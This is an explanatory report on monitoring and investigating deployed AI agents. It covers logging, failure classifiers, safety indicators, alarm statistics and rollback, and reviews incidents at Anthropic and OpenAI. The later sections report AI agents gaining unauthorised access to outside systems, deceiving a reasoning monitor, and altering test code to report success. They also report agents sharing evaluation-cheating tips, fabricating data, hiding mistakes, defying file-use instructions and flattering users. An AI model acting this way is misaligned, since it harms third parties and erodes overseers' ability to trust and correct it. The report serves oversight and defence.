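Tests and red-team attacks depend on somebody imagining what customers will do, but once the refund agent is live, the retailer can observe them directly. At 50,000 conversations a day, the agent handles more in a week than the 300,000 in the big test before launch. But nobody has checked these live conversations for disclosures, and checking them is most of the work of monitoring.

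### What to record

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into the agent's inputs, steps and outputs. The inputs can be hard to reconstruct because the agent's instructions come from the company that runs it, the surrounding software and the model's supplier. When the system is live, the company also needs to know which version was running, when a person stepped in and what happened to the customer afterwards.

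| Record | In the refund agent's log | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Model, prompt, tools, filter and settings | Shows whether a rise in failures began with an update |
| Inputs | Messages, the logged-in account, pages the agent read | Shows what the agent knew, including any instructions an attacker planted |
| Tool calls | Every order lookup and payment, with the reply, including calls the tool refused | Reveals near misses that never reached a customer |
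| Outputs | Each message as the customer received it | Lets the retailer count disclosures |
| Interventions | Messages the filter blocked, takeovers by clerks | Shows how often a safeguard prevented the harm |
| Outcomes | Complaints, disputed refunds, later corrections | Reveals harm in conversations that looked fine |

Data on outcomes should come from a source other than the agent. If the agent writes "I have refunded £40", the retailer should take the refund amount from the payment system.

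How long to keep these records depends on how long a failure can go unnoticed. A customer may not find out for months that the agent gave her address to her sister. But British data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary, and after a year the log would hold 18 million conversations full of names and addresses. The retailer might keep complete transcripts for a year, and then only entries without personal data, such as version numbers and the names of the tools the agent called. It would keep conversations that are part of an open complaint until the complaint is closed.

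The retailer replaces each customer's details in the transcripts with a code, using the same code wherever that customer appears, and stores the key separately. A reviewer can then see that the agent gave customer 4417 the address of customer 9032 without learning who either of them is. Deleting names and addresses would also protect customers, but it would hide such disclosures, because the reviewer couldn't see that an address belonged to someone other than the person in the chat. The software will miss some personal details in free text, so few people should have access to the transcripts, and the retailer should log who reads what. Kirgis and colleagues recommend the same combination of redaction and restricted access when outsiders need to study a developer's logs.

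The record must also be hard for staff or the agent to alter. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that modified a test's code so that it always reported success. The retailer should therefore use separate software to write the log and give the agent no permission to change it. Each entry can include a short fingerprint calculated from the previous entry, so that if anyone later removes or edits an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. Missing entries are a more ordinary problem. If the web server counted 50,000 conversations and the log contains 49,200, the missing 800 may be the ones that crashed, which would make the log unrepresentative.

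### Finding failures in the logs

The simplest method is to have a clerk read a random 1% of conversations. That is 500 a day, which takes about eight hours at a minute each. If the agent is exactly at its threshold of 1 disclosure in 100,000 conversations, it makes 0.5 disclosures a day, and the clerk will see one every 200 days on average. Random reading works much better for common failures. The limit set in the hazard log for promising a refund against the rules is 1 in 2,000 conversations, or 25 a day, and at that rate the clerk would see one every four days. The clerk may also notice kinds of failure that nobody had thought to look for.

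Choosing which conversations to read helps reviewers find rare failures. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests reading more conversations from rare but important categories, as well as those that contain error messages or are unusually long. Suppose 1,000 conversations a day involve more than one account, and 80% of disclosures happen in them. A clerk who reads 500 of these a day will find a disclosure every five days on average. The clerk would miss the 20% of disclosures that happen in other conversations, so some of the reading should stay random.

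The retailer needs an automatic classifier to cover all conversations. Dubois and colleagues first tried a crude one, searching for phrases such as "sorry" and "not able" to find cases in which a model had refused a task. The search missed clear refusals because models refused in so many other ways, so the team switched to an AI model with written definitions of four degrees of refusal. Some AI classifiers have started doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it, and some report content that isn't there, so Dubois and colleagues have them cite the relevant passage.

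Large developers use classifiers in layers because running the best one on everything would cost too much. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for the company's internal traffic that starts with probes of the model's internal activity, followed by AI reviewers, investigating agents and finally people. Misses accumulate across the layers. If the first layer passes on 90% of the real failures and the second recognises 80% of those, 28% never reach the human reviewers.

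The retailer therefore needs to know how many disclosures its classifier misses. The usual method, which Dubois and colleagues recommend, is to have people read a sample of the unflagged conversations. This works for failures that are reasonably common. But if there are 0.5 disclosures a day and the classifier misses half of them, a clerk who reads 500 unflagged conversations daily will find about one missed disclosure a year. Planting known disclosures, as the retailer did with its test grader, gives a quicker but somewhat optimistic estimate.

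Complaints provide a second estimate. Suppose that over four months the classifier finds 30 disclosures and customers report 12, including 6 that the classifier also found. The classifier found half of the disclosures that customers reported, so the true total is probably around 60. With only 12 reports, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 25% to 75%. The estimate also assumes that the classifier is as likely to find disclosures that customers don't report as those they do. If both mainly catch the blatant ones, the true total is higher.

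Complaints alone are a poor measure of disclosures, because the person whose address the system disclosed was not in the chat and may never hear of it. Customers' replies provide more evidence. A customer who writes "that's not my street", for example, has reported a disclosure without making a formal complaint. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models can find previously unknown kinds of misbehaviour from the way users respond.

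Reading logs closely can also show that the test itself is flawed. Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs of 13 models on a test in which an AI agent serves simulated airline customers. Of the 50 tasks, 25 had errors, such as an official answer that contradicted the airline's policy. When the team excluded these tasks, the average share of tasks that a model could be expected to complete five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The team also found a weakness that the scores had hidden. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both older models, scored about the same, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to let a pushy customer talk it into a credit, refund or upgrade that the policy forbade.

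One objection to using AI models to check other AI models is that the checkers must themselves be checked. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. This is plausible for a behaviour as well defined as a disclosure, but less so when the transcript contains a persuasive argument that nothing is wrong.

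### Anthropic's search through its own logs

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its stored logs for anything similar. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a Claude model reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

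Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, so if Anthropic had read a random 1% of the runs, it would have had a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. It could not have relied on complaints either, because neither of the two organisations it had reached had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic used the stored logs to find all three incidents within two days of starting to look. But the earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic lists real-time monitoring among the measures that would have revealed the problem sooner.

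In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, Anthropic found that the search had missed a set of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as severe. That result is reassuring, but by itself it shows with 95% confidence only that the scan catches more than 47% of such incidents, and Anthropic knew about all four before it ran the scan.

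Anthropic then checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that can block an action as it happens caught such behaviour reliably. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the incident that worried the company most. In that run, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation, and its reasoning led the monitor to the same mistake. The retailer could reduce this risk by giving one of its classifiers only the tool calls and outgoing messages, without the agent's explanations.

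### Leading and lagging indicators

A count from the logs becomes a safety indicator once somebody links it to a claim and sets a limit. The driverless-car industry has developed this idea in most detail, in the American standard UL 4600. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that each of the standard's *safety performance indicators* is tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the indicator crosses its limit, the claim is false and somebody has to act. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) counts how smoothly a car takes a corner as ordinary performance, not as a safety indicator.

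*Lagging* indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions, while *leading* indicators measure events that tend to precede harm, such as how often a single sensor fails to detect a pedestrian. Lagging indicators alone are not enough under UL 4600, because they reveal a problem only after an accident. The standard also requires the company to record which version of the car each measurement came from.

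The retailer might choose these four:

| Claim | Indicator | Type | Limit | Preset response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 100,000 conversations contains a disclosure | Confirmed disclosures | Lagging | 16 in 20 days, or 4 in one day | Switch off order lookups |
| The order tool opens only the logged-in account | Conversations in which the tool blocked another account's order | Leading | 75 a day | Read them all; undo any recent update |
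| The classifier catches nearly every disclosure | Share of 200 planted disclosures it catches each month | Leading | Below 95% | Repair the classifier and recalculate the alarm limits |
| Clerks can take over difficult conversations | Share of handovers that wait over ten minutes | Leading | Above 5% | Bring in more clerks |

The big advantage of leading indicators is that they count frequent events, so changes show up quickly. Suppose the order tool normally blocks something in 50 conversations a day. If an update doubles that, the retailer will see about 100 the next day, well above what chance would produce. If disclosures double from 0.5 to 1 a day, the retailer will need weeks to notice.

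The number of blocked attempts is a useful warning only if it rises and falls with the danger. It might double because a newspaper told readers to check on their relatives' parcels, even though the tool still blocked every attempt. UL 4600 strongly recommends comparing the predictions from leading indicators with the harm that followed, and adjusting the indicators accordingly. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, similarly says that indicators for major industrial accidents should have a causal link with the risk. JRC's *Safety Performance Indicators*, guidance for the chemical industry, warns that irrelevant indicators draw attention away from real dangers and leave managers basing decisions on numbers.

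A claim can also be false while its indicator stays within the limit. Ratiu and colleagues propose watching for this directly. If a disclosure occurs and none of the leading indicators had moved, the set has a gap, and somebody should find out which indicator would have given warning. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) treats the absence of violations as a reason for more confidence in a claim. This is reasonable if the indicator would have crossed its limit had the claim been false, but often it would not have.

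### Setting the alarm

At its threshold, the agent makes an average of 5 disclosures in ten days, but the actual number varies. If disclosures occur independently and the retailer expects *m* of them, the number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* disclosures is e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!. With 5 expected, there will be 7 or more in about a quarter of ten-day periods, so an alarm set at 7 would go off too often.

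Suppose the retailer sets the alarm at 10 disclosures in ten days and its classifier finds every disclosure. An agent at the threshold will set off the alarm about 3% of the time. If the disclosure rate doubles, the retailer expects 10 disclosures in that period, and the alarm sounds only 54% of the time. A longer period distinguishes the two rates better. With an alarm at 16 disclosures in 20 days, the false alarm rate rises to about 5%, but the alarm sounds 84% of the time when the disclosure rate doubles. However, disclosures continue for another ten days before anybody reacts.

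If the classifier misses half of the disclosures and nobody knows it, an agent whose disclosure rate is twice its threshold will appear to be at the threshold.

| Alarm | Disclosures the classifier finds | Sounds at the threshold | Sounds at double the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 10 days | All | 3% | 54% |
| 16 in 20 days | All | 5% | 84% |
| 10 in 10 days | Half | 0.03% | 3% |
| 16 in 20 days | Half | Under 0.01% | 5% |
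| 6 in 10 days | Half | 4% | 38% |
| 10 in 20 days | Half | 3% | 54% |
| 16 in 40 days | Half | 5% | 84% |

The 20-day alarm, which used to catch a doubled rate 84% of the time, now catches it 5% of the time. If the retailer knows the miss rate, it can lower the limits, as in the last three rows, but it then needs twice as many days to learn the same thing. This makes the third indicator in the retailer's list as important as the first. Conversely, if a classifier upgrade raises detection from 50% to 80%, the count of disclosures rises by 60% even though the agent behaves as before. Dubois and colleagues advise revalidating the whole classifier whenever the model behind it changes.

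The 3% chance of a false alarm applies to a single ten-day period. An agent that stays exactly at its threshold for a year goes through 36 such periods and has about a 69% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. This is less of a concern because such an agent is barely acceptable. An agent at half the threshold has about a 1% chance over the year. Both yearly chances are higher if the retailer checks the last ten days every morning.

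Neither alarm is meant to catch a sudden increase. A faulty update might raise disclosures tenfold, from the threshold rate of 0.5 a day to 5, and the retailer shouldn't wait ten days to find out. A separate alarm that sounds at 4 or more disclosures in a single day would catch that increase on its first day 73% of the time. At the threshold rate, it would sound by chance about once every year and a half. All these alarms assume that disclosures are independent, so someone has to check whether several came from the same customer, as when one confused customer sets off four in an afternoon.

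### Waymo's record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes its crash counts. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death is 95% lower, which amounts to 55 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had.

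The comparison is stronger than most company statistics because anyone can trace the crashes to reports that the company must file with the American road safety regulator. The figure for human drivers includes an adjustment for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%. The figure for serious crashes is less certain. If 55 fewer crashes is a 95% reduction, only about 3 occurred, and allowing for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo has now driven nearly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a car would need to show that it is as safe as a human driver, but their calculation concerned deaths and assumed that none occurred.

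The reduction also varies with the kind of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

The human figures exclude freeways, so the record can't be used to judge how safely Waymo drives on them. The crash count would also leave out a car that drove onto a closed road without hitting anything.

All of this is consistent with the 82%, because a lagging indicator covers only the harm it counts, on the roads where it counts it. A leading indicator should pick up events such as driving into a closed road. Koopman and Widen (2024) describe such a gap in San Francisco, where robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. Often there was no crash. A car had stopped because it couldn't handle a situation safely, and although this protected its passengers, it blocked the fire engine.

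### Staged release, rollback and preset responses

In a staged release, the retailer uses a new version of the agent in a random 1% of conversations, then 10%, then all of them. At each stage, it compares the new version with the old one, which is serving the other customers on the same days. If an update had a fault that disclosed data in 1 of 500 conversations, it would cause 100 disclosures on the first day of a full release, but only one at the 1% stage.

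The small stages cannot confirm that the agent meets its threshold. At 500 conversations a day, the retailer would need 600 days to collect 300,000. A week at 1% without a disclosure rules out rates above about 1 in 1,200, and another week at 10% rules out rates above about 1 in 13,000. So a staged release complements the test before launch but can't replace it. A staged release also fails if the early group is unusual. If the retailer starts with its own staff, or only with customers who write in English, the fault may not appear until the last stage.

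If something goes wrong, the retailer returns to the previous version, which engineers call a rollback. This works only if the whole old version still exists, including its prompt, tool permissions and model. The supplier may retire the old model, so the retailer should make sure the contract keeps it available. The retailer should also rehearse the rollback and time it. A rollback stops further disclosures but doesn't retrieve the addresses that customers have already seen.

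Responders should know in advance what they will do at each limit, because during an alarm there will always be a reason to wait another day. Ratiu and colleagues describe a range of responses for driverless cars, from lowering speeds, through keeping cars out of certain areas, to grounding the whole fleet. The retailer could take a middle course by switching off order lookups while the agent keeps answering general questions. A safeguard that halts everything can itself cause harm, as when a robotaxi stops in front of a fire engine. Switching off the whole agent would send 50,000 conversations a day to clerks who normally handle just over 2,000, and customers with urgent problems would get no answer.

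Some responses are too urgent to wait for a meeting. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to a Japanese news report on it, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Withdrawing a system can also slow its developer's work. An OpenAI employee quoted in the newsletter thezvi said that this happened when the company took a well-liked internal system out of use for further testing.

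Many AI teams already release in stages, watch for changes and can roll back. DNV's *AssuranceOps* argues that these practices keep a system running but don't show whether it is still safe, because nobody has linked the measurements to particular claims. After a rollback, for example, the retailer should be able to say which of its claims relied on the withdrawn version.

### What regulators ask for

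The retailer can choose how to monitor its agent, but makers of medical devices have legal duties. In the United States, a manufacturer must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. The deadline is five working days when urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm to the public. For certain higher-risk devices, the FDA can order the manufacturer to run a surveillance study after the product goes on sale.

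The reporting duty begins when the manufacturer learns of an event. This works well when a nurse sees a pump break, but less well when an AI system slowly gets worse at reading scans from a new type of scanner, because each wrong answer on its own may not look like a malfunction. American law does let makers of such software set some responses in advance. A manufacturer can submit a plan to the FDA that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

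Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Providers must use the data to check that each system still meets the Act's requirements and, where relevant, to examine how it interacts with other AI systems. They must set out their monitoring in a written plan, and the effort should be proportionate to the risk. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

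The retailer's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. If it did, Article 72 would still leave the retailer to choose its own indicators, alarm limits and acceptable miss rates. A company could collect data diligently with a classifier that misses half of all failures. The Act does require providers to keep logs for at least six months. Anthropic found its January incident in August, by which time a company that kept its logs for only six months would probably have deleted the evidence.

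## Investigating incidents and near misses

A rollback stops the refund agent from disclosing more addresses, but it doesn't explain why the agent disclosed any. Until the retailer finds the cause, the next version may do the same. Most proposals for investigating AI incidents borrow from aviation, which has decades of practice.

### The aviation model

NASA removes pilots' names from their confidential reports before it shares them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, also waives its penalties for most unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. Without these protections, a pilot who nearly landed on the wrong runway would have good reason not to report it.

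A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It doesn't write rules or impose fines, and since 1975 it has been independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. This independence matters because the regulator may have contributed to an accident, for example by approving a faulty design. Under international rules, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, and American law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue and the FAA can still impose penalties, but they have to make their own case.

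The board ends its investigations with recommendations. It can't force anyone to follow them, but the Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to those it receives. The board also publishes which recommendations remain open, so if a second aircraft crashes for the same reason, the public can see who didn't act on the advice.

Aviation investigators also look beyond the pilot. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a classification from aviation that starts with the unsafe act and works back through the conditions that led to it, the supervision, and the organisation's practices. The paper's framework for AI agents also traces a chain of causes.

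### From a complaint to a tested explanation

Suppose a customer asks the refund agent when someone will collect her broken kettle. The agent offers to send a courier to an address in Leeds, and she replies, "That's not my street."

The retailer begins with triage, which means deciding how serious the event is, whether it is still happening and who needs to know. This disclosure could be serious because the person in Leeds may be hiding from someone. British data protection law gives the retailer 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the disclosure is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the retailer must also tell the person affected. Any disclosure may have a cause that is easy to remove, so the retailer doesn't file this one as expected just because the agent's limit allows one every two days, or 180 a year. It can't study them all in depth, so it chooses those that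 reveal an address and those that match no cause in its hazard log, and this disclosure meets both criteria.

Before anyone changes anything, the retailer copies the transcript, the tool calls, the prompt, the settings and the exact version of the model. A hasty rollback can destroy this evidence. The supplier should keep its records too, since it may otherwise delete them soon. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and, by agreement, stored nothing for some approved customers. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a standard period, extending it when an investigation needs more time, and keeping logs longer where agents handle money or accounts.

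The retailer can now build a timeline, noting the source of each entry:

| When | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | An engineer edits the prompt so that the agent uses clerks' notes and customers needn't repeat themselves | Change log |
| 10 March | Another team speeds up the software that returns conversations from clerks to the agent | Change log |
| 12 March | A clerk sees notes about the wrong customer, closes the chat and mentions it to a colleague | Interview |
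| 24 March, 14:02 | A clerk returns two conversations within a second, and the software attaches one customer's notes to the other's conversation | Tool log |
| 24 March, 14:03 | The agent offers to send a courier to Leeds | Message log |
| 24 March, 14:04 | The customer objects | Message log |

The order tool, which opens only the logged-in account, had worked throughout. The agent got the address from a clerk's notes. A search of the logs found 14 conversations with the wrong notes since 10 March, or one a day. The agent disclosed an address in two of them, and the other 12 were near misses.

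Ezell and colleagues sort possible causes into three groups and link each to the information that an investigator needs to check it:

| Factors | What they cover | In this case | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the standing prompt, the software around the model | The software mixes up notes, and the prompt encourages the agent to use them | Change logs, documentation, access to the same version |
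| Contextual | The task, the tools, the information the agent receives | The notes describe another customer | Everything the agent read, and the state and errors of its tools |
| Cognitive | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The agent overlooks the different name in the notes | The agent's written reasoning, messages and actions |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only as a label for errors that an observer can see, and they don't assume that a model thinks like a person. They also warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its action. The groups overlap, so an investigator should use whichever one points to a remedy.

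Their list of factors omits who approved a change or ignored a warning, so the retailer has to add the organisational causes itself. The retailer's rules listed what to retest after a change to the model, the prompt or the tools, but left out the software that returns conversations from clerks, and nobody tested it. The clerk who saw the wrong notes on 12 March had a target for conversations per hour and nowhere to report the error.

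So far, the retailer's explanation is supported only by the timing of events. To test it, engineers rerun the conversation 200 times on the saved version with the wrong notes, and the agent discloses the address 30 times, or 15%. With the right notes, it never does. With the wrong notes and the prompt from before 3 March, it discloses the address 4 times, or 2%. The software fault therefore created the conditions for the disclosure, and the prompt edit made it several times as likely. At a 15% disclosure rate, an average of between five and six near misses come before the first disclosure, so giving clerks a way to report oddities might have prevented both disclosures.

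If the engineers can't reproduce the failure, they shouldn't conclude that it was a fluke. The supplier may have changed the model, or the rerun may lack an input that the agent had the first time.

Reruns are even more important when the model may have deliberately acted against its developer's wishes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action alone doesn't show this, since the model may have had a benign reason. If it misunderstood its instructions, a simple filter that blocks the command may be enough to prevent a repeat. But a model that is deliberately evading control will find a way around the filter, so its developer will need stronger and more expensive safeguards.

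The retailer restores the old prompt and has the software reject notes that carry another customer's code. It also extends its retest rules and gives clerks a reporting form that doesn't count against their targets. Each correction gets an owner and a deadline, and stays open until someone else has checked it.

Checking the software fix by counting disclosures would be slow. The fault caused about 0.15 disclosures a day, so by the rule of three, the retailer would need 20 days without one to rule out that the fault continues as before. The wrong notes reached the agent about once a day, so three days without any would give the same assurance. Engineers can learn more in an afternoon by running hundreds of trials in the test copy, each returning two conversations at the same moment.

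### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI published an unusually full account of one such failure. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had generally done well in offline evaluations, which use prepared questions to test areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. It had also done well in A/B tests, in which a small share of users receive the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. No test in the launch process specifically measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users but also covered questions about suicide and health.

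Accounts differ on how clear the warnings were. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly "off", but that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but that management released it anyway because users in the A/B tests came back more often. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* attributes a similar account to New York Times reporters who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI mainly needed a better test if nobody had identified the problem, but it also needed a rule about who can stop a release if managers overruled a team that had.

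OpenAI says that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have made the model more sycophantic when combined. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this because they also relied on thumbs-up ratings and on how people used the model, and a model trained to win users' approval will tend to do well on such measures.

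OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. It monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that there was a problem with the model's behaviour. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it could do quickly, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

The rollback did not end the problem, since the March version that OpenAI restored also had sycophancy issues, as The Decoder notes. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. A triage team might have treated those emails as reports of incidents or near misses.

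OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said little more than that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin", but compared the fuller account of 2 May to a good report on a computer outage.

In the fuller account, OpenAI promised to let issues such as deception, unreliability and problems with personality block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence against the launch is testers' judgement. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, would give hands-on testing more weight, and would sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

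These changes address the decision as well as the model, as an aviation investigator would want. But the list has no deadlines, and no outside body tracks it. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment to confirm it. To test how three changes to the model interact, it would have to train eight versions, one for each combination, and measure how sycophantic each is.

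### OpenAI's disclosure procedure

Outsiders usually depend on the developer to tell them when a model misbehaves in training or internal tests, whereas millions of people could see for themselves that GPT-4o was flattering them. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI agents had used a wiki site as a message board to share tips on cheating in evaluations. OpenAI did not say when it had learned of this. It denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour.

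On 16 September OpenAI published its own procedure, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee may flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which generally involve complex cases and third parties, take longer. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but legal or security obligations can delay the details.

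OpenAI published six cases on the same day:

- A model put instructions into its own summaries, including directions to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- Models in training tried to hide mistakes and invented missing historical data.
- A model looked for other people's exposed access keys, and fabricated earnings figures when it couldn't get the real ones.
- Models twice uploaded material to public websites without asking the user.
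- Models exchanged requests and answers across training tasks that should have been separate.
- Agents uploaded a workbook to public websites, despite instructions to use only local files.

OpenAI said it had observed the behaviour in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest case to October, eleven months before. Both can be true if OpenAI noticed some cases late. An aviation investigator would want to know when each case happened and when it was noticed, because the gap shows how well monitoring works.

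An employee who wants to disclose a case but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) also prohibits retaliation and offers anonymous channels. These measures give some protection, but the people who receive the report still work for the company it may embarrass, whereas pilots can report to NASA.

### An inquiry on the developer's terms

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let outsiders investigate. The resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms of the investigation in detail.

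Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days. They had agreed on two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators could question staff and spoke to nine researchers in some depth.

The investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, which also set the period they would cover, from 26 June to 13 July. Almost everything they read came from the last week of that period. The agreement excluded earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards, and the quality of its investigation and planned remedies. This left the organisational causes largely to OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*,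 writes that OpenAI's own report shows it did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack peaked. The company conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

METR's team could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team therefore couldn't test its explanations by rerunning the model under different conditions.

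The evidence also depended on what OpenAI provided. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators then revised their report considerably. To check whether the new set was complete, they took 100 random messages between agents and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

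Three people couldn't read all this in six days, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The model overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two sets of transcripts in another. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators found no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have noticed any.

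OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. In return, METR could describe the terms of the inquiry and state whether important omissions remained. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. OpenAI also allowed only thirty word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased some other passages.

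METR also disclosed that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and the inquiry gave the public far more detail than it would otherwise have had. But an investigator who didn't depend on developers' invitations would not face this pressure.

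### Proposals for stronger investigations

METR got less than it had asked for in late July, when it called on developers to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the questions METR wants answered, including which safeguards were active, whether the agent deceived anyone, whether it would have done worse in other circumstances, which training runs encouraged the behaviour, and whether the planned remedies address the cause.

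To answer these questions, investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months and suggests narrower early investigations to establish basic facts. Its May report documented 44 incidents at four large developers, so METR also wants to know which ones belong to a pattern.

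Others want a public body to investigate incidents. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, a news site, argue that no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the July attack. They propose a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and bring in specialists such as METR. Such a body would not need permission to investigate, but it would still have to compete with developers to hire people who understand frontier models.

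The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict an advanced model if it made a written finding of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to CFO Dive. In aviation, separate agencies ground aircraft and investigate crashes. People may speak more freely to investigators who can't shut down their project.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, as passed in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents the Act covers involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed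 to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

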